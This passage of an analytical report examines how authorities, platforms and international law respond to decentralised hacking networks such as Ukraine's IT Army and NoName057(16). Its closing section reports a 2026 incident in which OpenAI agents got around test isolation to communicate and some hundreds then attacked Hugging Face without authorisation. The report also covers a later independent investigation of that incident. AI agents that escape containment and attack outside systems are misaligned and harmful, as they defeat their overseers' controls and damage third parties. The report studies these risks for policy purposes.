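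The police might stop Anna's boycott from growing by arresting her in the first week. A month later, the student and the other organisers would carry on without her. An early arrest may work best, but it is also the hardest to justify, because by then Anna has only asked people not to buy a drink.

### Removing communities from platforms

A platform controls its users' accounts, so it can remove a community by closing hundreds of them at once, without finding out anybody's real name or sending police to another country. However, it can't remove the community from other services.

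Johnson and colleagues followed clusters of users who promoted hatred, mostly on Facebook and its Russian competitor VKontakte. After Facebook banned the Ku Klux Klan, a racist American movement, nearly 60 Klan clusters remained on VKontakte. Ukraine then blocked VKontakte. Each ban was sensible enough, but together they helped send some of the Klan's supporters back to Facebook, where they wrote the movement's name in Cyrillic letters, which made it harder for English-language filters to detect.

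The same researchers used a mathematical model to argue that policing one platform can help hatred spread on another. In the model, clusters on a poorly policed platform can pass material to each other directly or by a shortcut through a better-policed one. Each shortcut makes moderators more suspicious, which makes the others riskier to use. If moderators close some shortcuts, the rest can become less risky, and material travels faster. This result depends on the assumption that the risk rises in step with the number of shortcuts. Johnson and colleagues call their model highly idealised, so it is some evidence that a ban could backfire, but weaker evidence that bans usually do.

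They also recommend banning small clusters first, almost the reverse of what the hub calculation suggests. Large clusters grow out of small ones, so when a platform bans the largest, others of similar size soon replace them. Small clusters are also easier to find. Their other proposals are to ban a small random selection of users, encourage opponents of hatred to form their own clusters, and set rival hate groups against each other. The argument for starting with small clusters makes sense, but their figures for how well each proposal would work come from models.

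Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, provide better evidence that removals can help. They studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Its audience was the people who had recently interacted with those members or seen more than four of their posts. Thomas and Wahedi followed a 10 per cent sample of each audience, 26,359 people in all, daily for 44 days. Because the removals happened at different times, they could compare an audience that had just lost its organisation with others that had not yet lost theirs. This helped them separate the effect of the removals from that of the George Floyd protests, which started during the study and led to a jump in hateful content for everybody.

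Before the removals, people in the audience saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item less, a fall of roughly 10 per cent, and the loss of the removed members' own posts explained only part of the drop. They also interacted less with one another. But the quarter who had seen the most of the organisation's content saw and posted more hateful material for a while. In a longer comparison of 73 days, even this group was engaging less with hateful material within two months.

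Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, which benefits from evidence that its removals work. Their study design is strong, but they could only see what people did on Facebook, so someone who left for Telegram and posted twice as much there would look like a success for the removals.

Studies that follow people to other sites are less encouraging. In January 2021, after the attack on the United States Capitol, Google, Apple and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with the far right. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* found that Parler's users became more active on other fringe sites, and that their total activity on fringe sites did not fall significantly.

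In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti and colleagues (2023) examined communities that had moved from Reddit to the site Voat after a ban. Members of the conspiracy community GreatAwakening were much more likely than others to rebuild their old connections there. Monti and colleagues warn that a ban may reduce a community to a smaller group of its most committed and hateful users.

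Followers who stay on a platform may remain cohesive without the group's official accounts. Twitter removed the Proud Boys, a violent American far-right group, in August 2018. *Subdued but Unbroken* (Zhong and Zhang, 2025) analysed over 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's supporters, from a year before the removal to a year after. It found that the removal did little to reduce the supporters' cohesion, judged by whether they still posted about the same themes, shared each other's posts and identified with the group.

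These results are compatible. A removal protects people on the edge of a network, who might have joined if the posts had kept appearing in their feeds, but it has much less effect on the core members. That is worthwhile for a platform that wants fewer people to see hatred, though it may not be for a bank under attack, because a few hundred committed people with the right program can keep its website down.

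### Seizing servers

Police can sometimes disable the machines that a network depends on, if they can find them and every country where the machines are located cooperates. The immediate effects can be large. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reviews several earlier cases. When the FBI shut down services that carry out DDoS attacks for money, the number of attacks fell significantly, but the market soon recovered. After the FBI closed Silk Road, an online drug market, several smaller markets took over the trade. The seizure of RaidForums, where criminals traded stolen data, led others to open at least three successors.

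In July 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated Operation Eastwood against NoName057(16), the pro-Russian group that pays its participants. Volunteers install the group's attack program, which gets its targets from central servers, much as the IT Army's programs do. Europol estimated that the group had about 4,000 supporters and a network of several hundred servers.

Police from a dozen countries took part. According to Europol, they disrupted more than 100 servers, took most of the group's central infrastructure offline and searched 24 homes. They arrested two people, one in France and one in Spain. Germany issued warrants for six suspects living in Russia. The authorities also messaged more than 1,000 supporters to warn that they could face prosecution.

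Within days, NoName057(16) was claiming new attacks. In January 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre named the group in a warning that pro-Russian volunteers were still trying to disrupt British organisations. The group could recover because it could rent new servers, its program was still on volunteers' computers, and it could use Telegram to tell them what to do next. Its main organisers were also out of reach. Sherman (2022) explains in *Untangling the Russian web* that Russia lets patriotic hackers operate freely as long as they attack foreign targets, do not undermine the government's aims and do what officials ask.

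The operation may have partly succeeded even though the group survived. The warnings may have scared off casual participants, most of whom had probably assumed that nobody knew who they were. The group's public claims of new attacks are poor evidence of its strength, because it has every reason to claim as many as it can. An outside observer's count of attacks, from several months before the operation to several months after it, would show whether the operation weakened the group and for how long.

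NoName057(16) may also be less independent than it appears. In December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that a Russian state organisation had created it as a covert project. If they are right, the group has a sponsor that can pay for new servers. The sponsor could perhaps also shut the group down, but European police would have no way to make Russia do so.

### Blocking software that has no operator

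A server belongs to somebody, but some programs keep running without anyone in charge. One is Tornado Cash, which hides where money comes from. It runs on Ethereum, a public network of thousands of computers that all keep the same record of payments and run the same programs.

Suppose 100 people each deposit one unit of Ethereum's currency into Tornado Cash, and each receives a different secret code. Clara uses hers to withdraw one unit to a new address. The code proves that she made one of the 100 deposits but does not reveal which one. The program lets her withdraw the money whether she is a thief or a donor who wants to hide her support for Ukraine from Russia. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change its central parts, so they could not have excluded a thief.

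In August 2022 the United States Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use the program. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was close to the total amount that had ever passed through the program. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, could link at least $1.5 billion of it to crime.

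Companies reacted quickly. GitHub, a code-sharing site, removed the project, and the Tornado Cash website went offline. Firms that connect ordinary users to Ethereum stopped passing on requests to Tornado Cash. Some of the businesses that add new payments to the public record refused any that involved it, but others accepted them, so payments were usually delayed rather than blocked. Deposits fell sharply, but the program still worked for anyone who could reach it directly, which professional thieves can do more easily than most donors.

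Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign persons and organisations, but the court held that the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash were not property, because no one could own them, sell them or keep others from using them. The judges accepted that this left a gap in the law and said that closing it was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

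The government could still prosecute people. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, which prosecutors could bring again. A conviction may discourage other programmers from building such tools, but it doesn't affect a program that Storm can no longer change. The developers of the IT Army's attack program had a similar problem when they tried to keep it from hostile users who already had copies. Companies that release AI models for anyone to download have the same problem.

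The sanctions worked best on the parts that had an owner, such as the website. To affect the program itself, a law would have had to bind the thousands of people around the world who keep Ethereum running, most of whom are not Americans.

### Could intermediaries act together?

One might object that these attempts failed because they were piecemeal. A network needs a place for its members to talk, file storage, a web address and an internet connection, and it would stop if every company supplying these refused service at once. On this view, the companies together hold an off switch but have not agreed to use it.

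The closest thing to a test is the campaign against Kiwi Farms, an online forum whose members harass people, especially transgender and autistic people. Some of their victims have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in Canada that a transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers came to her home. She started a campaign to make technology companies drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had stayed in Russia earlier that year, did so 12 days after the campaign began, citing an immediate threat to life. A Russian competitor took over but dropped the forum after two days. Other providers also dropped it, and eventually several of the roughly 15 companies that carry traffic between the world's largest networks refused to carry traffic for the forum.

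Vu and colleagues could measure the effect because they had been collecting the forum's posts for years and had 10.1 million by the end of 2022. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October. Some members moved to Telegram in the meantime. The owner had copies of everything, found other companies to carry the traffic and restored the site. By then the people behind the campaign had lost interest. Activity settled at about half its earlier level. About 87 per cent of casual users had left, but half of the core members stayed, and newcomers became more toxic during their first weeks.

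Halving a forum like this is a considerable success, and it suggests that intermediaries can achieve more together than separately. Kiwi Farms was an easier target than a swarm because it had one owner, one collection of posts and one main address. It still survived, because it needed only one willing company for each service.

Suppose a network can use any of 20 hosting companies and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. With 50 companies, it is about 0.5 per cent. A public campaign or a law can make refusals much more likely, but a company in a country that sympathises with the network may see the network's notoriety as good advertising.

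A network is easier to stop when it depends on a chokepoint, a service that few parties control, such as the Apple and Google app stores that supply nearly all phone apps. In March 2022 Telegram could have closed the IT Army's channel and cut the organisers off from 300,000 subscribers. That would have done severe damage in the first week, when the volunteers had no other way to find each other. It would have mattered less a year later, when volunteers had installed the programs and the target list was kept elsewhere. Even a chokepoint is therefore most effective early, when it is least clear what the network will become.

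Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one company after another are unlikely to be very effective unless the authorities can also arrest, restrain or deter the people who keep the service running. A forum has few such people, but in an open-source network anyone who knows how to open a new channel can fill that role.

### The "long night" and the case for due process

Robb would find intermediaries that could act together to stop any network more frightening than most swarms. He calls this danger "the long night", a single approved view of the world that nobody can challenge because every platform removes anyone who questions it. He thought the United States was heading that way between 2020 and 2022. His main example is the days after the attack on the Capitol, when the large platforms removed Donald Trump almost simultaneously. He expected AI to worsen the danger because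 it could read and assess the posts of billions of people at once.

Robb's fear has not come true so far. He says the trend reversed after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and Rutt thought public opinion had begun to turn a year earlier. Parler's users and Kiwi Farms' members found other places to talk within weeks. The gaps in control that make a swarm hard to stop also protect dissidents, so closing them will expose dissidents too.

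Companies often have no obligation to explain such removals. Robb complains that their terms of service have replaced the Bill of Rights, even though a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. The comparison is imperfect because the Bill of Rights protects Americans' basic freedoms from government, while a private company may normally choose whom it serves. It fits better when a few companies control a chokepoint, or when they act together under pressure from a government that could not lawfully silence the same people itself.

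Rutt had a personal reason to agree. The day after Joe Biden's inauguration, Facebook permanently deleted his account and those of two others who ran a discussion group with him. It gave no reason and allowed no appeal. He says the company reversed its decision within about 12 hours, after the podcaster Joe Rogan complained publicly and friends contacted people inside Facebook. Most users who lose an account by mistake don't have that kind of help.

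Robb would require a platform to tell people what they have done wrong and give them a proper process before silencing them, but would still allow bans for threats and stalking. Under Rutt's more elaborate proposal, a platform would have to quote both the user's words and the rule they broke. The user could then stake money and take the case to an independent arbitrator, and the platform would pay ten times the stake if it lost. A user with no money could let others put up the stake for a share of the winnings. This would make careless bans expensive, but it would also favour cases that look profitable to gamblers, and a platform could avoid the risk by leaving up threats it ought to remove.

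Robb's proposals conflict with each other. He wants circuit breakers that work within hours of an outrage, but he also wants notice and a process before anyone is silenced. A limit on forwarding avoids this conflict because it applies to everyone without accusing them of anything. A ban doesn't avoid it, and advance notice can defeat the ban's purpose. In 2021, the company that managed Kiwi Farms' web address gave the forum 14 days to find a replacement, and the forum moved without interruption.

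Courts deal with urgent cases by issuing a temporary order and holding a full hearing afterwards. A platform could similarly suspend a group that is organising violence, tell its members at once which posts and which rule led to the suspension, and have someone independent decide within a week whether it should stand. The group would have time to prepare its return, but it would probably return anyway. Even the combined effort against Kiwi Farms kept the forum offline for only about a week at a time.

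## What law can ask of members, sponsors and toolmakers

The law applies to an open-source network one party at a time, because no court can summon the network itself. A court can try a student who runs an attack program, and the victim's government can demand compensation from the state that told her to run it. What the law can require of each party depends on what someone can prove about that party.

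In wartime the most important rules come from international humanitarian law, which limits how anyone may fight, whatever their cause. *Civilian hackers in war* (Rodenhäuser, 2026) explains how it applies to online volunteers. Rodenhäuser is a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, and he tends to favour interpretations that protect civilians. Governments disagree about several of these interpretations.

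### A volunteer in Lisbon

Suppose Marta, a student in Lisbon, is angry about the bombing of Ukrainian cities. She installs an attack program, picks a Russian bank from a list on Telegram and lets her computer and a few thousand others flood the bank's website for a weekend.

Humanitarian law applies to Marta, although she is a private person in a country at peace, because she acted because of the war. International tribunals ask whether the armed conflict played a substantial part in a person's ability or decision to act, the way they acted or their purpose. A gang that stole from the same bank purely for profit would be subject only to ordinary criminal law. Judges have held private citizens to the laws of war since the trials of German industrialists after the Second World War.

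The law distinguishes combatants, who belong to one side's armed forces, from civilians. The enemy may attack combatants, but if it captures them it must normally treat them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them for lawful acts of war. It may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities, but it can prosecute those who have fought under ordinary criminal law.

Marta is a civilian. To count as a combatant, she would have to join a state's forces or an organised group whose commander answers to that state and can discipline its members. A Telegram channel that anyone can join is not such a group, so she has no protection from prosecution. Flooding a website is a crime in most countries with computer crime laws. Portugal could charge her, and Russia could too if she went there.

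It is less certain that she has broken humanitarian law. The bank is a civilian object, which nobody may attack, but governments disagree about whether a DDoS attack is an "attack" in the legal sense. Denmark and Israel look for physical damage or something comparable, which a website that is offline for a weekend does not suffer. France and the ICRC also count operations that disable their target. If the effects are temporary, France counts the operation only if the victim had to do something to restore the system, such as reinstalling it, so a DDoS attack might not qualify if the website recovers as soon as the flood stops. Rodenhäuser thinks a DDoS attack on an air raid warning system could amount to an attack even if the computers suffer no damage, because it could kill people who never hear the siren.

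He also argues that operations short of an attack can be unlawful, because the sides in a war must take constant care to spare civilians and direct their operations only against military objectives. This argument is weaker against Marta than against an army, because the treaty places those duties on the parties to the conflict. Rodenhäuser himself cites the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who finds it unclear whether private individuals must follow every rule whose violation is not a crime.

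Whether Russia could lawfully attack Marta is a separate matter. Under the ICRC's guidance, which some states do not fully accept, an act must meet three conditions to count as direct participation in hostilities.

- **Harm.** The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or else to cause death, injury or destruction. A bank's website going offline does neither. By the ICRC's guidance, even cutting off a town's electricity is not enough if it has no military effect.
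- **Direct causation.** The act must cause the harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does. Marta's computer achieves little alone, but adding its power to a particular DDoS attack on a military target could be enough.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be part of the hostilities, in support of one side and against another. Civilians who harm enemy civilians to support their country's political goals do not meet this condition. They might if a government used them as part of a military campaign.

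Marta does not meet the first condition and probably does not meet the third, so she keeps her protection from attack. In any case, Russia could not strike Lisbon without attacking Portugal.

The result would be different for a volunteer in Kyiv who disrupted the Russian army's communications. This could be lawful under humanitarian law, but the volunteer would become a lawful target while doing it and could still face trial if captured. Flooding a bank's servers is therefore safer for a volunteer than attacking the army, even though the law of war is meant to steer violence toward military targets.

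Feldstein and Ford (2025), in *The Digital in War*, argue that phones, drones and hacking have blurred the line between citizens and combatants, although Aurel Sari, a contributor to their series, denies that it has fully collapsed. Marta's case supports Sari, because the old categories can still be applied to it. They are harder to apply to people who do not know what they are attacking. Since October 2022 the IT Army's programs have fetched secret targets from a central list. Running one is rather like adding a computer to a botnet, a pool of remotely controlled machines, for unspecified attacks. Rodenhäuser does not consider adding a computer to a botnet in this way to be direct participation. But the volunteer cannot tell whether the target is a barracks or a hospital. The ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) expects civilian hackers to find out what the law forbids and obey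 it, which nobody can do without knowing the target.

### Eight rules and the hackers' answers

The ICRC (2023) published a short version of this law for hackers, in eight rules written by Rodenhäuser and his colleague Mauro Vignati. Hackers must not attack civilian objects, or use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike. When they attack a military target, they must do everything feasible to limit the harm to civilians. They must leave hospitals and humanitarian organisations alone, and must not attack dams, nuclear power stations or things people need to survive, such as drinking water. They must not threaten violence to terrorise civilians or incite others to break humanitarian law. They must keep to the rules even if the enemy does not.

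The ban on incitement would affect an open-source network most, because the ICRC applies it to sharing technical details that help others attack civilian institutions. Such networks improve their methods by sharing such details. The students' channel did this when it passed on extra addresses for the Asna pharmacies.

The IT Army at first told the BBC that it had not decided whether to follow the rules. PC Gamer's *Red Cross issues rules of engagement to war-focused hacker groups* reports that the IT Army said it did not attack medical targets, and objected that "adhering to the rules can place one party at a disadvantage". The leader of KillNet, a pro-Russian group that had reportedly attacked hospital websites in Ukraine and allied countries, asked why he should listen to the Red Cross. The Record's *‘War has no rules’* reports that KillNet and another pro-Russian group, Anonymous Sudan,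 called the rules "not viable". SC Magazine reported that the pro-Ukrainian group Hdr0 responded by defacing the Russian Red Cross's website.

Within days the two largest groups changed their minds. BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict* reports that they promised to reduce their attacks and comply, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine cyber-conflict* identifies them as KillNet and the IT Army.

There is little sign that the promise changed what the IT Army did. In March 2024, five months later, it attacked the payment system for public transport cards in Moscow and Kazan. The operation was plainly aimed at a civilian service, though the group's defenders could say that a DDoS attack of this kind is not an attack in the legal sense. The group seems to have spared hospitals, but Fendorf had found no attacks on health care before the rules existed, so this restraint cannot be credited to them.

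A fair test would count each group's targets before and after October 2023, and compare groups that accepted the rules with groups that refused. No such study seems to exist. KillNet would be the most informative case because it had attacked hospitals, so a study could check whether it stopped.

A promise from a group with a central target list, like the IT Army, is also more reliable than one from a looser group whose leader can only ask members to comply.

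### When a state answers for its volunteers

A state is generally not responsible for what private people do. The main exceptions are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. If private conduct counts as the state's own and breaks international law, the state must end the conduct and make reparation.

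Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the conduct of people who are in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control. The instructions must concern the specific operation. A minister who says that hackers should make the enemy suffer has not given such instructions, but an intelligence officer who gives volunteers a list of websites to attack on Monday probably has.

The standard for control comes from Nicaragua v. United States. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. The United States still lost much of the case for its own actions. Among other things, the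 court found that it had encouraged the contras to violate humanitarian law through a CIA manual.

A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a less demanding test to organised armed groups. Under this "overall control" test, a state is responsible for a group's acts if it equips and finances the group and helps plan its general activity. If an intelligence service paid a disciplined group of hackers and planned their campaign, but did not know they would attack a hospital, the state would be responsible for the attack under overall control but not under effective control. The ICRC prefers the broader test, but the International Court of Justice rejected it in 2007. The choice matters little for most swarms, because overall control applies only to groups whose leaders can impose discipline.

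Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges that conduct and adopts it as its own, which requires more than praise. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, apparently without orders from the Iranian state. The court held that the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided that it should continue.

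The table applies these rules and Rodenhäuser's examples to a state that supports civilian hackers.

| What the state does | Does it answer for the attack? | Does it break a duty of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the hackers' aims or praises them in general terms | No | Not by that alone |
| Helps to create a loose group that meets online | No | Not by that alone |
| Supplies attack tools for hackers to use as they like | No | Yes, if it supplies them for unlawful attacks |
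| Urges hackers to attack civilian objects | No | Yes |
| Tells hackers to attack particular sites | Probably | Yes, if the attacks are unlawful |
| Adopts an attack as its own | Yes | Yes, if the attack is unlawful |

Fedorov's call for an IT army in February 2022 is not enough to make Ukraine responsible for what volunteers then did. The group's first list of 31 Russian targets is a harder case because it depends on who wrote the list. It was probably an instruction to attack those sites if the writer was a government official, but not if the writer was a volunteer. The same applies to every target on the later central list. Hactic's account of "generals" from the secret service is unconfirmed, but it would matter a great deal if those "generals" chose the targets.

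Fedorov also came close to the limits on encouragement. According to CEPA, he reported the IT Army's DDoS attack on Leonardo, a Russian airline booking system, and asked why Russian airports should operate if Ukrainian ones could not. He approved of the attack but probably did not adopt it, since he credited it to the IT Army. But in Rodenhäuser's view, officials must not encourage operations against civilian objects, and a minister's public approval of an attack may well encourage more of them.

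The effective control test therefore encourages sponsors to be vague. A sponsor can supply the money and the programs, leave the final decision to volunteers and escape responsibility for what they hit. But a much looser test could make a government answer for anyone who declares support for it online, and give the victim a legal argument for retaliating against people who had no power to stop the attack.

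### The duty to try

Many governments tolerate hackers without directing or encouraging them. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm that others cause from its territory. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships of mines in its waters, although the court did not establish who had laid them.

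All states have endorsed a similar norm that they should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with computers. Humanitarian law also requires states to ensure that people under their authority respect its rules. Neither duty requires a state to succeed in preventing violations. According to Rodenhäuser, how much a state must do under humanitarian law depends on whether it could foresee the violations, how grave they are, what means it has, and how much influence it has over the people involved.

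Portugal does not have to prevent Marta from ever installing a program. It could warn volunteers that they may be breaking the law. An American agency did this in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, when it told "patriotic hackers" that they would be committing felonies. Portugal could also explain humanitarian law to computing students, prosecute serious cases and act on complaints. A law that let civilians hack anyone on the enemy's side would violate the duty.

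The legal force of due diligence in cyberspace is disputed, partly because the norm for computers is worded with "should" and presented as a voluntary commitment. Rodenhäuser thinks the norm reflects an existing obligation, and France, Germany and the Netherlands take a similar view. Britain, Israel and the United States have doubted that states' practice has yet created a binding rule for cyberspace. Some of this caution is practical, because a state breaks the norm only if it knows about the activity, and attack traffic may pass through rented servers in a dozen countries whose governments have no idea what it is. Requiring them to know would push them to monitor far more of their citizens' communications. The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law has a firmer basis in the Geneva Conventions, but it covers only conduct connected with an armed conflict.

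Even in its weaker form, the norm gives a victim something useful to ask for. A government that cannot stop a network can still investigate an address the victim supplies, close a server and report what it found. If it refuses every request, the victim learns something about its intentions without proving who gave the orders. That evidence has limits, however, since Russia's tolerance of patriotic hackers is well known and nobody has been able to make it investigate them.

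### Programmers and the communities around them

The developer of an attack program may never carry out an attack. Rodenhäuser compares people who develop tools for one side in a war with workers in an arms factory, who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. A programmer who writes malware to exploit a particular weakness in an enemy system may be participating directly in them, because the work can be integral to a specific operation.

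Ordinary criminal law goes further. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to criminalise making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, if the maker intends someone to use them that way. It exempts tools for authorised testing. Prosecutors must therefore prove intent, since a company can use a flooding program to test how much traffic its own website can handle. Intent is easy to prove if a developer publishes such a program with a list of Russian banks, but a careful developer would leave out the list. Even a successful prosecution, like that of Roman Storm, doesn't remove the copies already in circulation.

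*Entering the Matrix* (Snow, 2015), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, therefore recommends working with the communities that develop such technologies over what it calls "hard policing". Jennifer Snow, then an Air Force major, wrote about technologies that have large effects, spread at least partly as digital files and need little equipment or investment. Her main example is 3D printing, and she also discusses synthetic biology. A gun design or drug recipe can cross a border as a file, leaving customs officers nothing to find.

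Two of her case studies show the contrast. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, the government investigated him for three years. It dropped the case in 1996, when people all over the world were already using PGP. The FBI took a different approach to biohackers, amateurs who do biology in home or community laboratories. Agents went to biohackers' meetings, explained the FBI's concerns and asked them to report anything suspicious.

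The encryption case is good evidence that a government cannot recall a program by threatening its author. The FBI's experience is weaker evidence that cooperation works, because an absence of disasters might only mean that few biohackers wanted to cause one. Conditions for cooperation were also unusually good, since the amateurs wanted to keep their hobby legal and members of a shared laboratory can notice when a newcomer asks for something odd.

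People who write attack programs in wartime share an interest with only one of the governments involved. The developers who closed their code to hostile users in July 2022 would probably have listened if Ukraine had asked them to exclude hospitals or make the program expire, but they would hardly have done so for Russia. Developers are therefore most likely to cooperate with a government they already support, and the people their programs harm have to rely on someone else. Companies that host the code could be more even-handed, but CSIS cites researchers who found that GitHub had banned pro-Russian attack tools while leaving most of the IT Army's online, although both broke its terms. It is hard to persuade programmers that a rule is meant to protect civilians if it seems to protect only those on one side.

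Snow also suggests that governments could gain capacity through cyber bounties and cyber privateering. A bounty pays whoever achieves a result. A privateer is a private party licensed by a state to attack that state's enemies, as some ships were until most maritime powers gave up the practice. Companies already pay bounties to people who report weaknesses in their software, with few problems. Paying strangers for attacks is much riskier, because the government does not know who will try, what methods they will use or what else they will damage.

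A licence would let the government set conditions and withdraw it from anyone who broke them, so it could restrain hackers more than it can through a Telegram channel. But it would also remove the legal distance that makes private hackers attractive, because a licence to attack a particular target is very close to an instruction under Article 8. The licensed hackers would remain civilians unless the state took them into its forces, so the enemy could still prosecute them. People who earn their living from attacks also have a reason to want the conflict to continue.

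### Standing the volunteers down

After an ordinary civil war, governments and the United Nations try to demobilise the fighters by collecting weapons, disbanding units and helping people find civilian work. A swarm needs something similar, because ending the fighting does not remove the programs from anyone's computer.

CSIS warns that the IT Army's tools could leave thousands of people able to carry out attacks, some of whom might turn to crime. That number probably overstates the danger, because someone who has installed a program and left it running has learned very little about hacking, and criminals could already buy DDoS attacks cheaply. The skilled members who broke into Russian systems are a greater worry, but there are far fewer of them, and the in-house team at least vetted its applicants.

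The organisers of a centralised network could do much of the shutdown themselves. They could empty the target list, send out a final update that removes the program, and delete the login details for servers that volunteers rented for them. They would also have to keep control of the web address from which the programs fetch their targets. If they let it lapse and the programs do not check who wrote the list, a stranger who registered the address could direct every machine still running the program. None of this would affect groups that use their own copies of the program.

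The volunteers need a reason to stop as well. A government could announce a date after which it will prosecute attacks, offer training or jobs to those with real skills, and thank the rest publicly. It could also promise not to prosecute earlier attacks, except for war crimes, though a promise from Ukraine would not bind prosecutors in Portugal or Russia. An early, public date would still help, because a volunteer who keeps attacking during a ceasefire may endanger it, and the other side may not believe that the government has lost control.

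### A reserve instead of a crowd

Estonia had less need to plan for demobilisation because it recruited its volunteers in peacetime. After cyber attacks on the country in 2007, it set up a Cyber Defence Unit within the Estonian Defence League, a voluntary military organisation. Computer specialists keep their civilian jobs and train with the unit in their spare time. CEPA says the League operates independently but follows the direction of the armed forces.

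Rodenhäuser mentions the unit as an example of a volunteer force that national law makes part of the armed forces. Its members can therefore be combatants in a war, with the right to prisoner-of-war status and protection from prosecution for lawful acts, but they give up a civilian's protection from attack. Estonia is responsible for what they do on duty because they belong to its forces, so a victim would not need to prove the state's effective control over an operation. An enemy would also know which government to ask for a ceasefire.

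Ukraine is trying to move toward such a system in the middle of a war. It began forming cyber forces under a presidential decree of August 2021, according to Babel's *Ukraine to create Cyber Forces of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, but the law that would define them has moved slowly. Members of parliament received the bill in December 2024 and did not vote on its first reading until October 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Draft law on CyberForces prepared for second reading* (2026) reports that the General Staff said in February 2026 that the text for the second reading was ready. In November 2026 the serviceman Viktor Taran complained in the Ukrainian outlet Focus that the bill was still stuck in parliament and that cyber units that had conducted offensive operations since February 2022 lacked a proper legal basis.

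The status of reservists seems to have changed since the first version, which let them serve temporarily without formally becoming military personnel, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's parliament backs creation of cyber forces in first reading*. That would have suited specialists with other jobs, but it could have left them with the legal risks of civilian hackers. In June, SUD.UA's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine Prepare to Create Cyber Forces* (2026) described a text that provides for a military reserve. Foreigners and stateless people could join if they passed a selection process, and reservists could serve remotely from anywhere if they had orders to do so.

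Under that text, Marta could perhaps attack a Russian military network from Lisbon as a Ukrainian reservist. If the law makes her a full member of the armed forces, Russia could not prosecute her for a lawful operation, but it could treat her as a combatant even when she was not at her computer. Her status would not excuse an unlawful attack on a bank. Portugal would also be in the awkward position of having part of another country's armed forces operating from its territory. Estonia's unit raises fewer such problems because it draws on Estonia's own population and was built mainly to defend Estonian networks.

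The Ukrainian bill would also pay bonuses, up to about 1.33 million hryvnias for a strategic operation that prevents aggression against the country. The bonuses would go to service members and employees who are under orders and whose superiors can discipline them, unlike people who collect an open bounty.

Neither model has room for everyone in a swarm. A reserve needs skilled people who can pass a selection process, and most of the IT Army's volunteers contributed little more than a computer and an internet connection. The bill also allows the new force to work with volunteer organisations outside it. If those organisations go on attacking Russian targets, Ukraine will have a disciplined reserve alongside a crowd it still does not command, and Russia will have to guess which of them carried out each attack.

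## When the members are AI agents or the tools are open AI models

Few of the IT Army's volunteers knew how to break into computer systems, but an AI agent may be able to do it for them. Agents could make a network faster and more dangerous, but they also depend on computing power, and often on a company that can cut off their access.

The best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found a way to communicate during a test meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a technical report the following month, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

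### How agents differ from volunteers

If agents can find and exploit weaknesses on their own, an untrained volunteer could join the serious attacks that the IT Army left to its in-house team. The number of skilled people would no longer limit what the network can do.

Agents also don't get bored, whereas many of the IT Army's volunteers did. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on impossible tasks. But every agent uses computing power, so it stops when its budget runs out or somebody stops paying.

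Copying also becomes faster, because an agent can run a working program as soon as another agent shares it, whereas an insurgent who copied a bomb design still had to build the bomb.

Replacing volunteers with AI agents may weaken restraint most by removing the people who would have refused. Among a thousand volunteers, some will refuse to attack a pharmacy, and a few will argue against it. If one person directs a thousand agents, only that person has to be willing. Developers train agents to refuse harmful requests, but copies of the same model are likely to all refuse or all agree.

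Granovetter's model shows why uniformity among agents matters. Suppose 100 agents are copies of one model, and each joins an attack once it sees five others taking part. If an operator orders four other agents to attack, all 100 stay out, but if the operator orders five, all 100 join at once. In a human crowd with mixed thresholds, some people would usually hold back. Real agents would behave less uniformly than this because they differ in their instructions and in what they have seen. Uniformity could also help restraint, because a developer who trains one model to refuse has trained every unmodified copy.

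### A network that nobody planned

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the messages the agents exchanged and about 1,300 logs of their actions and written reasoning.

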